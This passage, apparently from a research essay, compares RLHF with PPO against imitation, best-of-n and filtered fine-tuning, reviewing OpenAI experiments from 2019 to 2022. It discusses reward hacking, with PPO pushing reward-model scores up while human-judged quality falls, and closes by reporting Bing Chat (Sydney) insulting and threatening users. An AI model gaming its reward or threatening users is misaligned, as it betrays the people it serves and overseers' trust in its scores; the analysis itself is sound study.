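| Model that picks one | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.26 | 0.59 |

Lower is better, so the model that produces a muddle 30 percent of the time scores better on forward KL, and the one that almost never does scores better on reverse KL. A user who wants one good answer would prefer the second model. But a model that matched the target exactly would score zero on both measures, so this argument should matter less as models improve.

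The reward matters even for a perfect model. Suppose the demonstrations contain a good answer 60 percent of the time and a poor one 40 percent. SFT at its best reproduces those proportions, which is what Stiennon and colleagues meant when they complained that the model has to put probability on low-quality demonstrations. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a reward 1 higher for the good answer, the RLHF target gives it

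$$\frac{0.6\,e^{2}}{0.6\,e^{2} + 0.4} \approx 92 \text{ percent}.$$

Reversing the KL without adding a reward can be disastrous. Christiano gave an example in *Against mimicry*, an early post on Arbital. A person stacks blocks successfully 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks them over the other 5 percent. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The person never stacks slowly, so any slow stacking makes the robot's reverse KL infinite, while failing every time gives a KL of only $\ln 20 \approx 3$. The robot therefore imitates best, by this measure, when it always fails. Christiano thought the sensible response was to maximise something instead, such as a rater's score for the robot's actions.

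Concentrating on a few answers also has a drawback. *WebGPT* noted that reinforcement learning makes a model's output less varied, so best-of-n has less variety to choose from. Stiennon and colleagues used their KL penalty partly to stop the model from settling on a single kind of answer. None of this requires PPO, since REINFORCE can maximise the same objective.

### How much of this filtered fine-tuning can do

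Filtered fine-tuning in repeated rounds uses scores on the model's own recent answers, so it should get most of these benefits. Lecture slides from McGill University write it as an objective. Leaving out a correction for length, the model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is at the top}\}\,\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a top-ranked answer and 0 for the rest. The online version samples from the current model $\pi_\phi$ instead. Each training step is then the same as a step of REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for the top answers and 0 for all others. The line between supervised and reinforcement learning has more or less disappeared at this point.

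The filter still never gives a negative reward, and this matters for the Han Solo question. Suppose the model gets the title right 10 percent of the time, gets it wrong 60 percent, and says "I don't know" 30 percent. If the filter keeps the best of four samples, it keeps the right title 34 percent of the time, "I don't know" 53 percent and a wrong title 13 percent. Training on these samples teaches the model to say "I don't know" more often, as it should. But if the filter keeps the best of sixteen, it keeps a lucky guess 81 percent of the time and "I don't know" only 19 percent, so the model learns to guess more often than it did before training.

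REINFORCE with the rewards from the table avoids this problem because it trains on the wrong guesses too. Guesses average about $-1.6$ and "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing becomes less common however many samples the model draws. A better filter could also solve the problem by keeping "I don't know" whenever most attempts at a question fail. The argument about truthfulness is therefore some reason to prefer reinforcement learning to the simplest filter, but it is still no reason to prefer PPO to REINFORCE.

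The distinctive parts of PPO address problems that imitation doesn't have. Goldberg lists credit assignment among the difficulties of reinforcement learning, because the score arrives at the end and training has to determine which words contributed to it. PPO's value network helps with that, and the clip makes it safer to reuse a batch. Both may be useful once a laboratory has chosen reinforcement learning, but they are no reason to choose it. Schulman told Chauhan on Talk RL that answering questions is "really like a contextual bandit problem", in which the whole answer is one choice followed by one reward. If so, estimating the value of every token may not add much.

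### Reasons that came after the choice

| Argument | Needs a score | Needs the model's own answers | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss treats all errors alike | yes | no | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 |
| The model must learn to continue its own text | some signal | yes | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 |
| Judgments can take a model past its demonstrators | yes | no, any varied answers will do | *WebGPT*, 2021 |
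| Imitation teaches a model to claim what it doesn't know | yes, for truth | yes | Gao, 2021 |
| Imitation gives no negative signal | yes | yes | Goldberg, 2023, from older theory |

OpenAI was training language models with PPO by 2019, so even the 2020 arguments were published after it had chosen reinforcement learning. They can still be evidence of what the group already thought, since most of the people who wrote them had also worked on the 2019 project, and Christiano's *Against mimicry* probably dates from before he joined OpenAI. His post supports maximising a rater's score but doesn't favour any particular algorithm.

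It is less clear that the argument about truthfulness was known so early. Leo Gao published it in December 2021 in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a month before InstructGPT and more than a year before Schulman's lecture. Gao described how a model trained to imitate people guesses what the person knew, without saying so, and then acts as if it were sure. He expected reinforcement learning to reward appropriate confidence, but he warned that the usual KL penalty discourages such corrections as much as any other change. *WebGPT* thanks him for work on future directions, so people at OpenAI may well have known the argument by then. It could have encouraged them to continue with RLHF, but there is no sign that it led them to start.

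Some researchers who worried about truthfulness in 2021 still saw a use for imitation. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) blamed GPT-3's falsehoods on its imitating the web, where plenty of people say that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They listed two basic remedies, which were reinforcement learning on people's judgments of truth and more imitation, this time of carefully chosen and annotated text.

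## What the experiments of 2019 to 2022 compared and found

By the end of 2022 OpenAI had published four main experiments with human judges, and in each a model trained with PPO beat one trained only to imitate. How much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning depends on what else differed between the two models.

### Copied sentences, 2019

Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In their two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book by 24 tokens. People then chose the best of four continuations, which meant the most cheerful in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other.

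On the style tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough for PPO to produce continuations that people preferred to the starting model's 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description. Using 20,000 choices did no better. The team also used PPO to train a model against a classifier that had learned to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones. People preferred the model whose reward was learned from human choices 77 percent of the time. This is good evidence for learning a reward from people's judgments of the actual task, but not evidence about PPO, since both models used PPO and differed in the reward.

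For summaries, the team used up to 60,000 human choices and compared the resulting model with several baselines. One was a supervised model trained to imitate the reference summaries in each dataset.

| Which summary people preferred | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| PPO over supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| PPO over reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| PPO over PPO that started from the supervised model | 80% | 74% |
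| PPO over the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| First three sentences over supervised model | 97% | 89% |

The last two rows weaken PPO's apparent success in the first two. Copying the first three sentences of the text, which requires no training, beat the supervised model at least as often as PPO did, and it also beat PPO. The PPO model had learned to do much the same, copying whole sentences 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news. The version that started from the supervised model copied far less, 6 and 30 percent, and people liked it less.

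Copying kept most of the PPO model's summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of its Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, against 8 and 19 for the supervised model. But they had wanted a model that could summarize in its own words, and they concluded that the labelers were judging something else. Labelers shown four summaries of a Reddit post picked the same one as the researchers 46 percent of the time. Random guessing would produce 25 percent agreement, and the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time.

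People from the same labeling company made the choices used in training and judged the final summaries. The experiment therefore showed that PPO could make a language model produce what labelers rewarded, which nobody at OpenAI had shown before at this scale, but it is poor evidence that PPO made better summaries than imitation would have. On ROUGE, an automatic score for word overlap with the reference summary, PPO alone did worse than the supervised model, and combining the two did best.

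### Better labels, 2020

Stiennon and colleagues fixed the labeling problem. Their labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries and used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters for the main experiments.

Labelers compared each model's summary with the one that the post's own author had written. They preferred the summary from a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model 61 percent of the time, and the summary from a supervised model ten times its size 43 percent of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model, the figure was about 70 percent. Labelers gave that model's summaries full marks 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the supervised model of the same size and 23 percent for the post authors' summaries.

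Some of this advantage came from the PPO models writing longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Adjusting for length lowered the best model's win rate to about 65 percent and removed about a third of its lead over the supervised model. The reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 63 percent of the time, while other people preferred it 76 percent of the time.

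The larger difficulty is that the supervised baseline imitated summaries Reddit users had written for other Reddit users, while the PPO model also learned from tens of thousands of judgments by paid labelers who knew what OpenAI wanted. A perfect imitator of those Reddit users would score 50 percent, so the baseline had little chance of winning. The missing comparison with an equally expensive set of good demonstrations is therefore important. Without training on any news summaries, the PPO models summarized news articles nearly as well as a model that had trained on them, and better than the supervised Reddit models. That makes it less likely that they had merely learned the labelers' taste in summaries of Reddit posts, but it doesn't show whether they did well because of PPO or because of the labelers' judgments.

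One experiment in the same paper separates the reward from the algorithm without using reinforcement learning. It used best-of-$n$ to select summaries by different metrics, and people judged the quality of the selected summaries. With ROUGE as the metric, quality peaked at a smaller $n$ and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models. Because the selection method was the same, the learned reward was clearly the better target. The main text does not compare PPO with best-of-$n$ using the same reward model.

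PPO also needed a limit on how far it optimized the reward model's score. The team trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, each with a different KL penalty. A little optimization improved the summaries, but more made them worse even as their predicted scores kept rising. Eventually, the higher the predicted score, the less people preferred the summaries.

### PPO loses to best-of-n, 2021

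*WebGPT* was the closest OpenAI came to a controlled comparison. The model answered questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum by searching Bing, following links, quoting passages and then writing an answer with references. People provided about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons, and about 16,000 of the comparisons went into training the reward model. PPO and best-of-n started from the same supervised model and used the same reward model, so neither had an advantage in human data.

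With 175-billion-parameter models, people preferred the best of 64 answers to the supervised model's answer 68 percent of the time, and preferred the PPO model's answer to the supervised model's 58 percent of the time. A preference of $p$ corresponds to a gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ on the reward model's scale, so best-of-64 gained 0.75 over the supervised model and PPO gained 0.32. If people's preferences follow this formula, they would choose best-of-64 over PPO about 61 percent of the time.

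The team offered four possible explanations:

1. Many attempts at an answer may help simply because they use more computation.
2. The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts the model can visit many more sites, and the choice among the results comes afterwards, with the benefit of hindsight.
3. The reward model had learned mainly from the answers of supervised and best-of-n models, so it may have had more errors for PPO to exploit.
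4. PPO has settings that need tuning, and best-of-n does not.

The first two would count against any method that trains a model to answer once, including filtered fine-tuning. The third is a fault in the data, which fresh comparisons on PPO's answers might have fixed. The fourth is the most relevant to the question of inherited skill, because Schulman, who invented PPO, was one of the project's four joint leaders. If he and his colleagues could not tune PPO well enough to match a method with no training, their expertise helped less on this task than one might think.

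Applying best-of-n to the PPO model gave little benefit over applying it to the supervised model, so the team left PPO out of the three models it presented as its main results. The laboratory was not locked into PPO, since it chose the simpler method when that method did better, despite having the code, the experience and a trained PPO model.

The supervised baseline also improved a good deal when the team used human ratings and reward model scores to tune how many passes it made through the demonstrations and how randomly it sampled its answers. This tuning alone closed much of the gap the team had first seen between imitation and PPO. Researchers who put far more work into PPO than into the baseline could easily report a large advantage that is mostly due to the difference in effort.

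The methods also differed in human labour. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so the 6,000 demonstrations took 1,500 hours and the reward model's 16,000 comparisons took some 2,700. In those 2,700 hours, people could have written about 10,700 more demonstrations. The team found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the supervised model's score by about 0.13. At that rate, the extra demonstrations would have added 0.19, and people would have preferred the resulting model to the original supervised model about 55 percent of the time. That is close to PPO's 58 percent and well below best-of-64's 68. The calculation is rough, since the scores came from a second reward model and nobody collected that many demonstrations. But it suggests that collecting comparisons was a better use of labour than collecting more demonstrations when the team used the reward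 model for best-of-n, and only barely better when they used it for PPO.

### InstructGPT and its customers' prompts, 2022

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. GPT-3 did worst. A good prompt improved it, supervised fine-tuning improved it more, and PPO improved it most. People liked the PPO models about equally with and without the added text prediction. InstructGPT is the version with the added text prediction, which the paper calls PPO-ptx.

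| InstructGPT's opponent, all with 175 billion parameters | How often people preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with a good prompt | 71% ± 4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on OpenAI's demonstrations | 73% ± 2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on T0 | 79% ± 4 |

FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks, such as classification and translation, with instructions attached. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each.

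Plain PPO, without the text prediction, considerably damaged some of GPT-3's skills. On SQuADv2, a reading test scored out of 100, GPT-3 got 64 without examples to follow. The supervised model got 58, plain PPO got 44, and PPO-ptx got 60. Plain PPO therefore lost many more points than imitation did, and adding the text prediction recovered most of them. On a small model, raising the KL penalty to a hundred times its usual value did not undo the damage.

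The 73 percent against supervised fine-tuning is the number that people would naturally cite for reinforcement learning. The models behind it learned from very different prompts:

| Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, with demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model, with rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO, with no human labels | 0 | 31,144 |

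The test used customers' prompts, which made up 11 percent of the supervised model's training prompts, 80 percent of the reward model's and all of PPO's. The labelers' prompts were also more artificial, because the team built several training examples from each instruction by shuffling the sample answers that came with it. Demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for labelers' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. The supervised model therefore learned mostly from answers less than half as long as those written for customers' prompts, and it may have lost partly because its own answers were too short.

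People preferred the model trained on OpenAI's 13,000 demonstrations to the T0 model 73 percent of the time, and to the FLAN model 70 percent of the time. All three models were trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so changing the examples without changing the method produced a gap as large as the one between PPO and supervised fine-tuning. A difference in data could therefore explain PPO's win, though this comparison doesn't prove that it does.

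Two controls would have helped, and the team already had the materials for both. It could have fine-tuned the supervised model on the top-ranked answer to each of the reward model's prompts, which would have given that model the same prompts and some of the same human judgments. It could also have used the finished reward model for best-of-n, as its colleagues had just done for web search. Neither test appears in the main text or the appendices. Ouyang and colleagues mention the first among ideas for future work, as "simpler behavior cloning methods that use a subset of the comparison data". They also mention expert iteration, which resembles repeated rounds of filtered fine-tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, appeared more than a year later, so DPO was not available as a baseline.

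The appendices report extensive tuning of PPO, covering learning rates, batch sizes, starting models and amounts of text prediction. KL penalties of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best value was around 0.01 to 0.02. The team also tuned the supervised model, trying five to seven learning rates and several training lengths, and chose the final version by its reward model score. This baseline suffered more from a lack of the right data than from too little tuning.

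The results on truthfulness are also hard to interpret. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an automatic scorer rated 75 percent of the largest plain PPO model's answers both true and informative, against 27 percent for the supervised model. A gap in this direction would follow from Schulman's argument about imitation. But Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the test's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated PPO's gains. When people scored the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was small but statistically significant.

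Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger, and labelers who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences. The whole procedure made a better product, but the experiment could not show which part of the procedure was responsible.

### How hard each method can push

Best-of-n can over-optimise a reward model just as PPO can. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues measured this by treating one reward model as the truth and having it label comparisons in place of people. They trained other reward models on those labels, optimised against them with PPO or best-of-n, and checked how the "true" score changed.

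With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. For PPO the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the true score peaks at 1.8, at a KL divergence of about 20. At a divergence of 148 the gain has disappeared, and beyond that the model is worse than before training. The reward model's score can keep rising while the true score falls, so the decline would not show up in it.

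Best-of-n has a natural brake. If no two answers have the same score, picking the best of $n$ moves the distribution by exactly

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence for best-of-n is about 3.2 when $n = 64$ and about 5.9 when $n = 1{,}000$. The largest PPO model in *WebGPT* had reached about 12 when the team stopped training. Best-of-n would need some 440,000 samples per question to move that far, so the computation required keeps most users from moving too far. PPO can keep moving the model for as long as training continues, and Stiennon and colleagues pushed one of their summarization models to 250. In the *WebGPT* experiment, PPO moved almost four times as far as best-of-64 for less than half the gain. Some of that movement may have been harmless changes of wording, which add to the KL divergence without affecting quality.

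Gao and colleagues also found that answers with the same reward model score had similar true scores whether PPO or best-of-n had found them. This gives some reason to doubt that PPO is especially prone to exploiting the reward model's flaws, and it makes the third explanation in the web experiment look a little weaker. It also suggests that either method could have worked, as long as optimization stopped early enough.

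The exact curves may not carry over to human judgments, because a simulated judge is cheaper and more consistent than people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the study varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect, which a laboratory with a labeling budget would most like to know. The rise and fall also occurs with methods other than PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that have no separate reward model.

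### Paying once or paying for every answer

Best-of-n looks like the better method from the results so far, but it uses extra compute on every request. OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how many requests it takes for that extra compute to exceed the compute used to train with PPO.

Ouyang and colleagues report training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

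| 175-billion-parameter model | Training cost in petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

PPO used twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, but both used little compared with training the base model. To compare this with best-of-n, suppose an answer has 100 tokens. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so one answer takes about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ operations. The whole PPO run then used as much compute as generating 150 million extra answers.

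Best-of-64 generates 63 extra answers per request, so its total computation exceeds PPO's after about 2.4 million requests. Best-of-16 reaches that point after about 10 million requests, and best-of-4 after about 50 million. At a million requests a day, this would take less than three days for best-of-64 and seven weeks for best-of-4. These figures leave out the computation needed to score the answers and the longer wait, which are further disadvantages of best-of-n. But a researcher who wants to test only 1,000 questions can use best-of-64 with a tiny fraction of the computation PPO needs. The 2021 team recognised the same trade-off, finding that some sampling usually made good use of a fixed amount of computation but too much did not, and that reinforcement learning helped somewhat when less computation was available for each answer.

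The saving is a sound commercial reason to prefer training to best-of-n, but it applies equally to filtered fine-tuning. By the same rule of thumb, generating 64 answers to each of PPO's 31,000 prompts would have taken about 0.8 petaflop/s-days. If fine-tuning on the best answers took as much compute as the original supervised run, the total would have been under 6 petaflop/s-days, or a tenth of what PPO-ptx used. Several rounds might have been necessary, which would have taken more compute. Nobody had published a test of whether the resulting model would have been as good as the PPO-ptx model.

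### The evidence for each part by the end of 2022

The experiments supported using a learned reward. It beat a review classifier when both used PPO, beat ROUGE when both used best-of-n, and produced a clear gain on web questions without reinforcement learning. Anthropic's comparison of preference models with imitation also supported it. On their own, these results were a good reason to keep collecting comparisons.

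The evidence for on-policy data was weaker, because the experiments that seem to test it varied the source of the reward model's data instead. In 2019, labelers judged one model's latest samples, while for another model they judged only samples from the starting model. People preferred the first model's summaries about 65 percent of the time, but PPO had trained both models on fresh samples. Anthropic's test of weekly rounds had the same design. OpenAI published no run comparing a model trained on a fixed set of scored answers with one that kept generating new ones.

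There was hardly any evidence for the PPO update beyond the fact that it worked. None of these papers reports a trial of REINFORCE on the same reward. In the web experiment, the team went over each batch only once and used long, slow rounds of sampling, partly to make clipping happen often enough, but it still affected only 1 or 2 percent of tokens. InstructGPT's training also went over each batch once. Clipping may still have prevented an occasional disastrous update, and stability was a concern, since plain PPO runs in the InstructGPT project diverged at higher learning rates. But nobody had checked whether a simpler update with a lower learning rate would have done as well.

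OpenAI's reason for leaving out a better supervised baseline in 2020 was cost. That was a much weaker excuse by 2022, when the rankings already existed and a supervised run cost about a seven-hundredth as much as GPT-3. OpenAI also sold models made by filtered fine-tuning, so it may well have known more about this comparison than it published.

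## Which models of 2022 were trained with reinforcement learning, and what it added

For most of 2022, OpenAI used filtered fine-tuning to train the instruction-following models it sold through its API, the interface that lets other companies' programs send requests to a model. The InstructGPT paper did not include a model of this kind as a baseline, although OpenAI was already selling them. Text-davinci-003, the first model in the series to be trained with PPO, went on sale on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT appeared.

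### FeedME and the text-davinci models

In late 2022, OpenAI listed its training methods on a web page for researchers. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reprints two of the entries. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME ("feedback made easy"), which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It trained text-davinci-003 using PPO with reward models trained on human comparisons.

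| Model | Available from | Base model | Last stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First InstructGPT models | January 2021 | GPT-3 | supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | by January 2022 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | PPO |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | PPO |

FeedME used none of the three parts of reinforcement learning, because labelers did the filtering and the answers came from earlier models. But some researchers call fine-tuning on highly rated samples a kind of reinforcement learning, and by that definition text-davinci-002 would count as an RLHF model.

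OpenAI did not say in its announcement why it sold FeedME models when it had PPO models from its own research. One reason may have been compute, since PPO had needed far more of it than supervised fine-tuning. As with *WebGPT*, the company had a PPO model and chose something simpler, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its past work had locked it into PPO. But it did switch to PPO in November, presumably because it expected some benefit.

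### How RLHF got the credit

OpenAI's January 2022 announcement made it easy to assume that the InstructGPT models it sold were trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI called RLHF its core technique for training InstructGPT models, and said that these models were now the default on its API and that this was the first time its alignment research had gone into its product. In a footnote, it added that the models on the API were updated versions trained with a "similar but slightly different training method", which it would describe in a later publication. That method used the same human feedback data but left out reinforcement learning.

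Many careful readers missed the footnote or did not see what it implied. One outside researcher spent months telling dozens of people that text-davinci-002 showed odd behavior "due to RLHF". Nobody objected, and because these people seemed likely to know, the researcher took their silence as confirmation. Late in 2022 several sources told the researcher that OpenAI had not used RLHF for this model, and OpenAI's list of methods soon confirmed this. Somebody later accused the company of lying about its research. That seems too strong, given the footnote, but for most of a year OpenAI did little to correct a belief that made its published method look better.

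Outsiders did not know about the new base model either, because OpenAI had not yet made the name GPT-3.5 public. OpenAI had trained it on billions of lines of code as well as ordinary text. Anyone who compared GPT-3 with text-davinci-002 therefore saw the combined effect of a better base model and FeedME, and could easily credit all of it to reinforcement learning.

One of the odd habits the researcher had noticed was mode collapse, in which a model keeps returning to a few answers where a base model would give many. Reinforcement learning can cause this, but so can filtered fine-tuning. Suppose a model opens its stories in ten ways and labelers give full marks to only three of them. Fine-tuning on the stories with those three openings makes the other seven rarer, without a reward model or PPO. Christiano made a similar point in the comments under his 2023 essay, saying that almost all the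 differences critics attributed to RLHF already emerge from supervised fine-tuning.

However, text-davinci-002 may have learned partly by imitating models trained with reinforcement learning. When asked which models had written the top-rated answers it was trained on, Leike replied that they were a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few answers from base models, if any. He did not say whether the mix included PPO models.

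Even a small share of PPO answers could have mattered, because the filter keeps a larger fraction of the better model's answers. Suppose labelers give full marks to 20 percent of a PPO model's answers and 5 percent of a supervised model's. If the PPO model writes 20 of every 100 answers and the supervised model writes the rest, 4 from each survive, so PPO supplies half of the model-written training data.

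Text-davinci-002 shows that a company could sell a good assistant without running reinforcement learning on that assistant, but not that it could have done so without using it on any other model. Anthropic's supervised phase in *Constitutional AI* has the same limitation as evidence, since an RLHF model wrote its examples.

### Scale's comparison of 002 and 003

Two text-davinci models from 2022 shared a base model, so comparing them gave outsiders a rough test of what PPO added. Scale AI, the data-labeling company, made this comparison soon after the newer model came out. Its *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* covered sorting reviews, explaining the answers, summarizing and writing poetry.

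| Task | Sample | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort reviews as positive, negative or neutral, with four examples in the prompt | 250 Yelp reviews | 91.6% right | 87.2% right |
| The same, with no examples | the same 250 | much worse than with examples | over 30% higher than 002, about equal to 002 with examples |
| Explain the answer | 100 outputs | one example in the prompt | no examples, and better about 75% of the time |
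| Summarize the opening of a Wikipedia article | 60 articles | – | about 65% longer |

The first gap is 11 reviews out of 250 and could be due to chance, but the gap without examples is too large for that. A programmer can add four examples to a prompt once and reuse it for years, but a member of the public types only a request. Handling requests without examples therefore mattered more for a product like ChatGPT than a few points of accuracy with a well-built prompt.

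The clearest improvement was in verse, though Scale gave no numbers for it. When asked for a short rhyming poem about winter in New York, text-davinci-002 rhymed "descends" with "ends" and then mostly stopped rhyming. Text-davinci-003 wrote neat couplets, with rhymes such as "cold" and "bold".

The extra length is harder to judge. When Scale asked for one sentence, text-davinci-002 averaged 23 words and text-davinci-003 averaged 42. The shortest sentence from text-davinci-003 had 32 words. Scale thought the additional text was usually helpful, but also called the summaries wordy and recommended the older model to anyone who valued brevity. OpenAI's 2020 reward model had given long summaries higher scores even when people preferred a shorter version. PPO against a reward model with the same bias would produce longer text, so some of the apparent improvement in quality may come from that bias.

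Scale was also not neutral. It had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003, as it acknowledged, and the people who compared the explanations came from its own workforce. If they shared tastes with the people whose comparisons had trained the reward model, a PPO model would have an advantage with them that it might not have with other people. OpenAI's 2019 summaries had the same problem. Scale was also advertising a tool for comparing models, though it did publish results that favoured the older model.

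More importantly, the algorithm may not be the only difference between the two models. OpenAI told researchers that it generally used the best datasets available at the time, so even models with the same training method might have learned from different data. Text-davinci-003 came out eight months after the other model, and in that time OpenAI could have collected more customer prompts, improved its instructions to labelers and changed the demonstrations. Any of these might have helped the model with bare requests.

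### Two broader comparisons

In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested six OpenAI models on 21 datasets, covering tasks such as answering questions about a passage and deciding whether two sentences mean the same. Text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks, and worse on classifying sentiment and matching sentences by meaning. The team concluded that RLHF makes responses more human-like but does little for a model's ability to solve such tasks. However, they found that text-davinci-003 was the best model at matching sentences when the prompt contained no examples.

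Some of the drops were large. On restaurant reviews with no examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 judged opinions correctly 92 percent of the time and text-davinci-003 89 percent. When the team altered the reviews to reverse the opinion in question, the scores fell to 69 and 55 percent. On laptop reviews altered in the same way, text-davinci-002 scored 57 percent and text-davinci-003 47 percent with no examples, but with three examples text-davinci-003 scored 59 percent and text-davinci-002 57 percent. The scores of text-davinci-003 on these altered reviews also varied a lot with the wording of the prompt.

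This seems to contradict Scale, which had found the newer model far better at judging reviews when given no examples. The choice of prompts may explain the discrepancy. Ye and colleagues tried many and kept the three that worked best for each dataset, which would hide any advantage the newer model had with ordinary prompts. They also used 1,000 items per dataset for text-davinci-002 and the full dataset for text-davinci-003, so small differences between the two mean little.

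Their results for the base model help test whether reinforcement learning in particular damages a model's skills. On unaltered laptop reviews with three examples, the base of the GPT-3.5 series scored 97 percent, though on only 100 items. Text-davinci-002 scored 85 percent and text-davinci-003 scored 86. If the gap is real, most of the loss had already happened with FeedME.

None of these tests measures whether an answer was helpful to the person who had asked, which is what OpenAI was paying labelers to judge. A model could get much better at explaining a tax form without improving at matching sentences. In its email to customers about text-davinci-003, OpenAI promised better writing, the ability to follow more complex instructions, and longer texts. Scale's poems and explanations are closer to that promise than the 21 datasets are, but the datasets have right answers that don't depend on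 Scale's workforce.

A controlled comparison would start from one base model and use the same human judgments for both methods. Outsiders could not do this with OpenAI's models, but they could imitate FeedME on an open one. *SuperHF* (2023) did so with LLaMA, a base model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on the preferred answer in each of 49,516 pairs. It then applied RLHF to the fine-tuned model, using a reward model trained on the same pairs. RLHF only marginally raised the average reward on held-out prompts.

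That only weakly supports the view that FeedME captures most of the benefit. The same researchers' RLHF did not raise the reward when it started from plain LLaMA. OpenAI's PPO had raised people's ratings in every project where OpenAI tried it, so the researchers' version was probably worse. They used a modified copy of a public code library and did not have years of practice with it. Also, a reward model scored the answers, so the result does not show what people would have thought of them.

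### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with PPO. Some users wondered whether ChatGPT was instead a FeedME model, because the model name on its web page was "text-davinci-002-render", but that label is poor evidence against OpenAI's own description.

Within two months of ChatGPT's release, people were arguing over how much of its success came from RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now," and that imitation learning worked nearly as well. This baffled Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as about $10 billion of extra investment. He also doubted that others would have developed RLHF without Christiano's group.

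Habryka was wrong about the only difference. ChatGPT had a better base model than GPT-3, and text-davinci-002 had followed instructions since March. Christiano pointed to the step between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 and said that the head-to-head comparisons he had seen showed "real but modest effects". He thought three other things mattered much more:

- OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the people using it, while the API models were for developers.
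- It was much easier for ordinary people to try.
- Most people had not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was.

In his view the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used supervised learning on good dialogues.

Habryka replied that such dialogues would have been much more painful to produce. He also expected supervised training to give a company less control over what the model would say, and thought that controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that demonstrations seemed to give finer control, and that earlier chatbots had suffered mainly from far weaker base models. He said that supervised fine-tuning was worse, but didn't think the difference was large enough to have changed how the public reacted.

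Users disagreed too. One person who had used the API most days for a year saw a clear jump from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less obvious one to text-davinci-003. Another, who had got unimpressive results from small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT noticeably better at dialogue on the day it came out. These impressions are compatible if ChatGPT's improvement came from training on conversations, because the first user was comparing two instruction-following models and the second was comparing an instruction-following model with a chatbot.

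### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant code-named Sydney. Users soon posted conversations in which it insulted and threatened them. Habryka thought this settled much of the argument, because he believed Microsoft had used the best alternative to RLHF and the resulting product was not economically viable.

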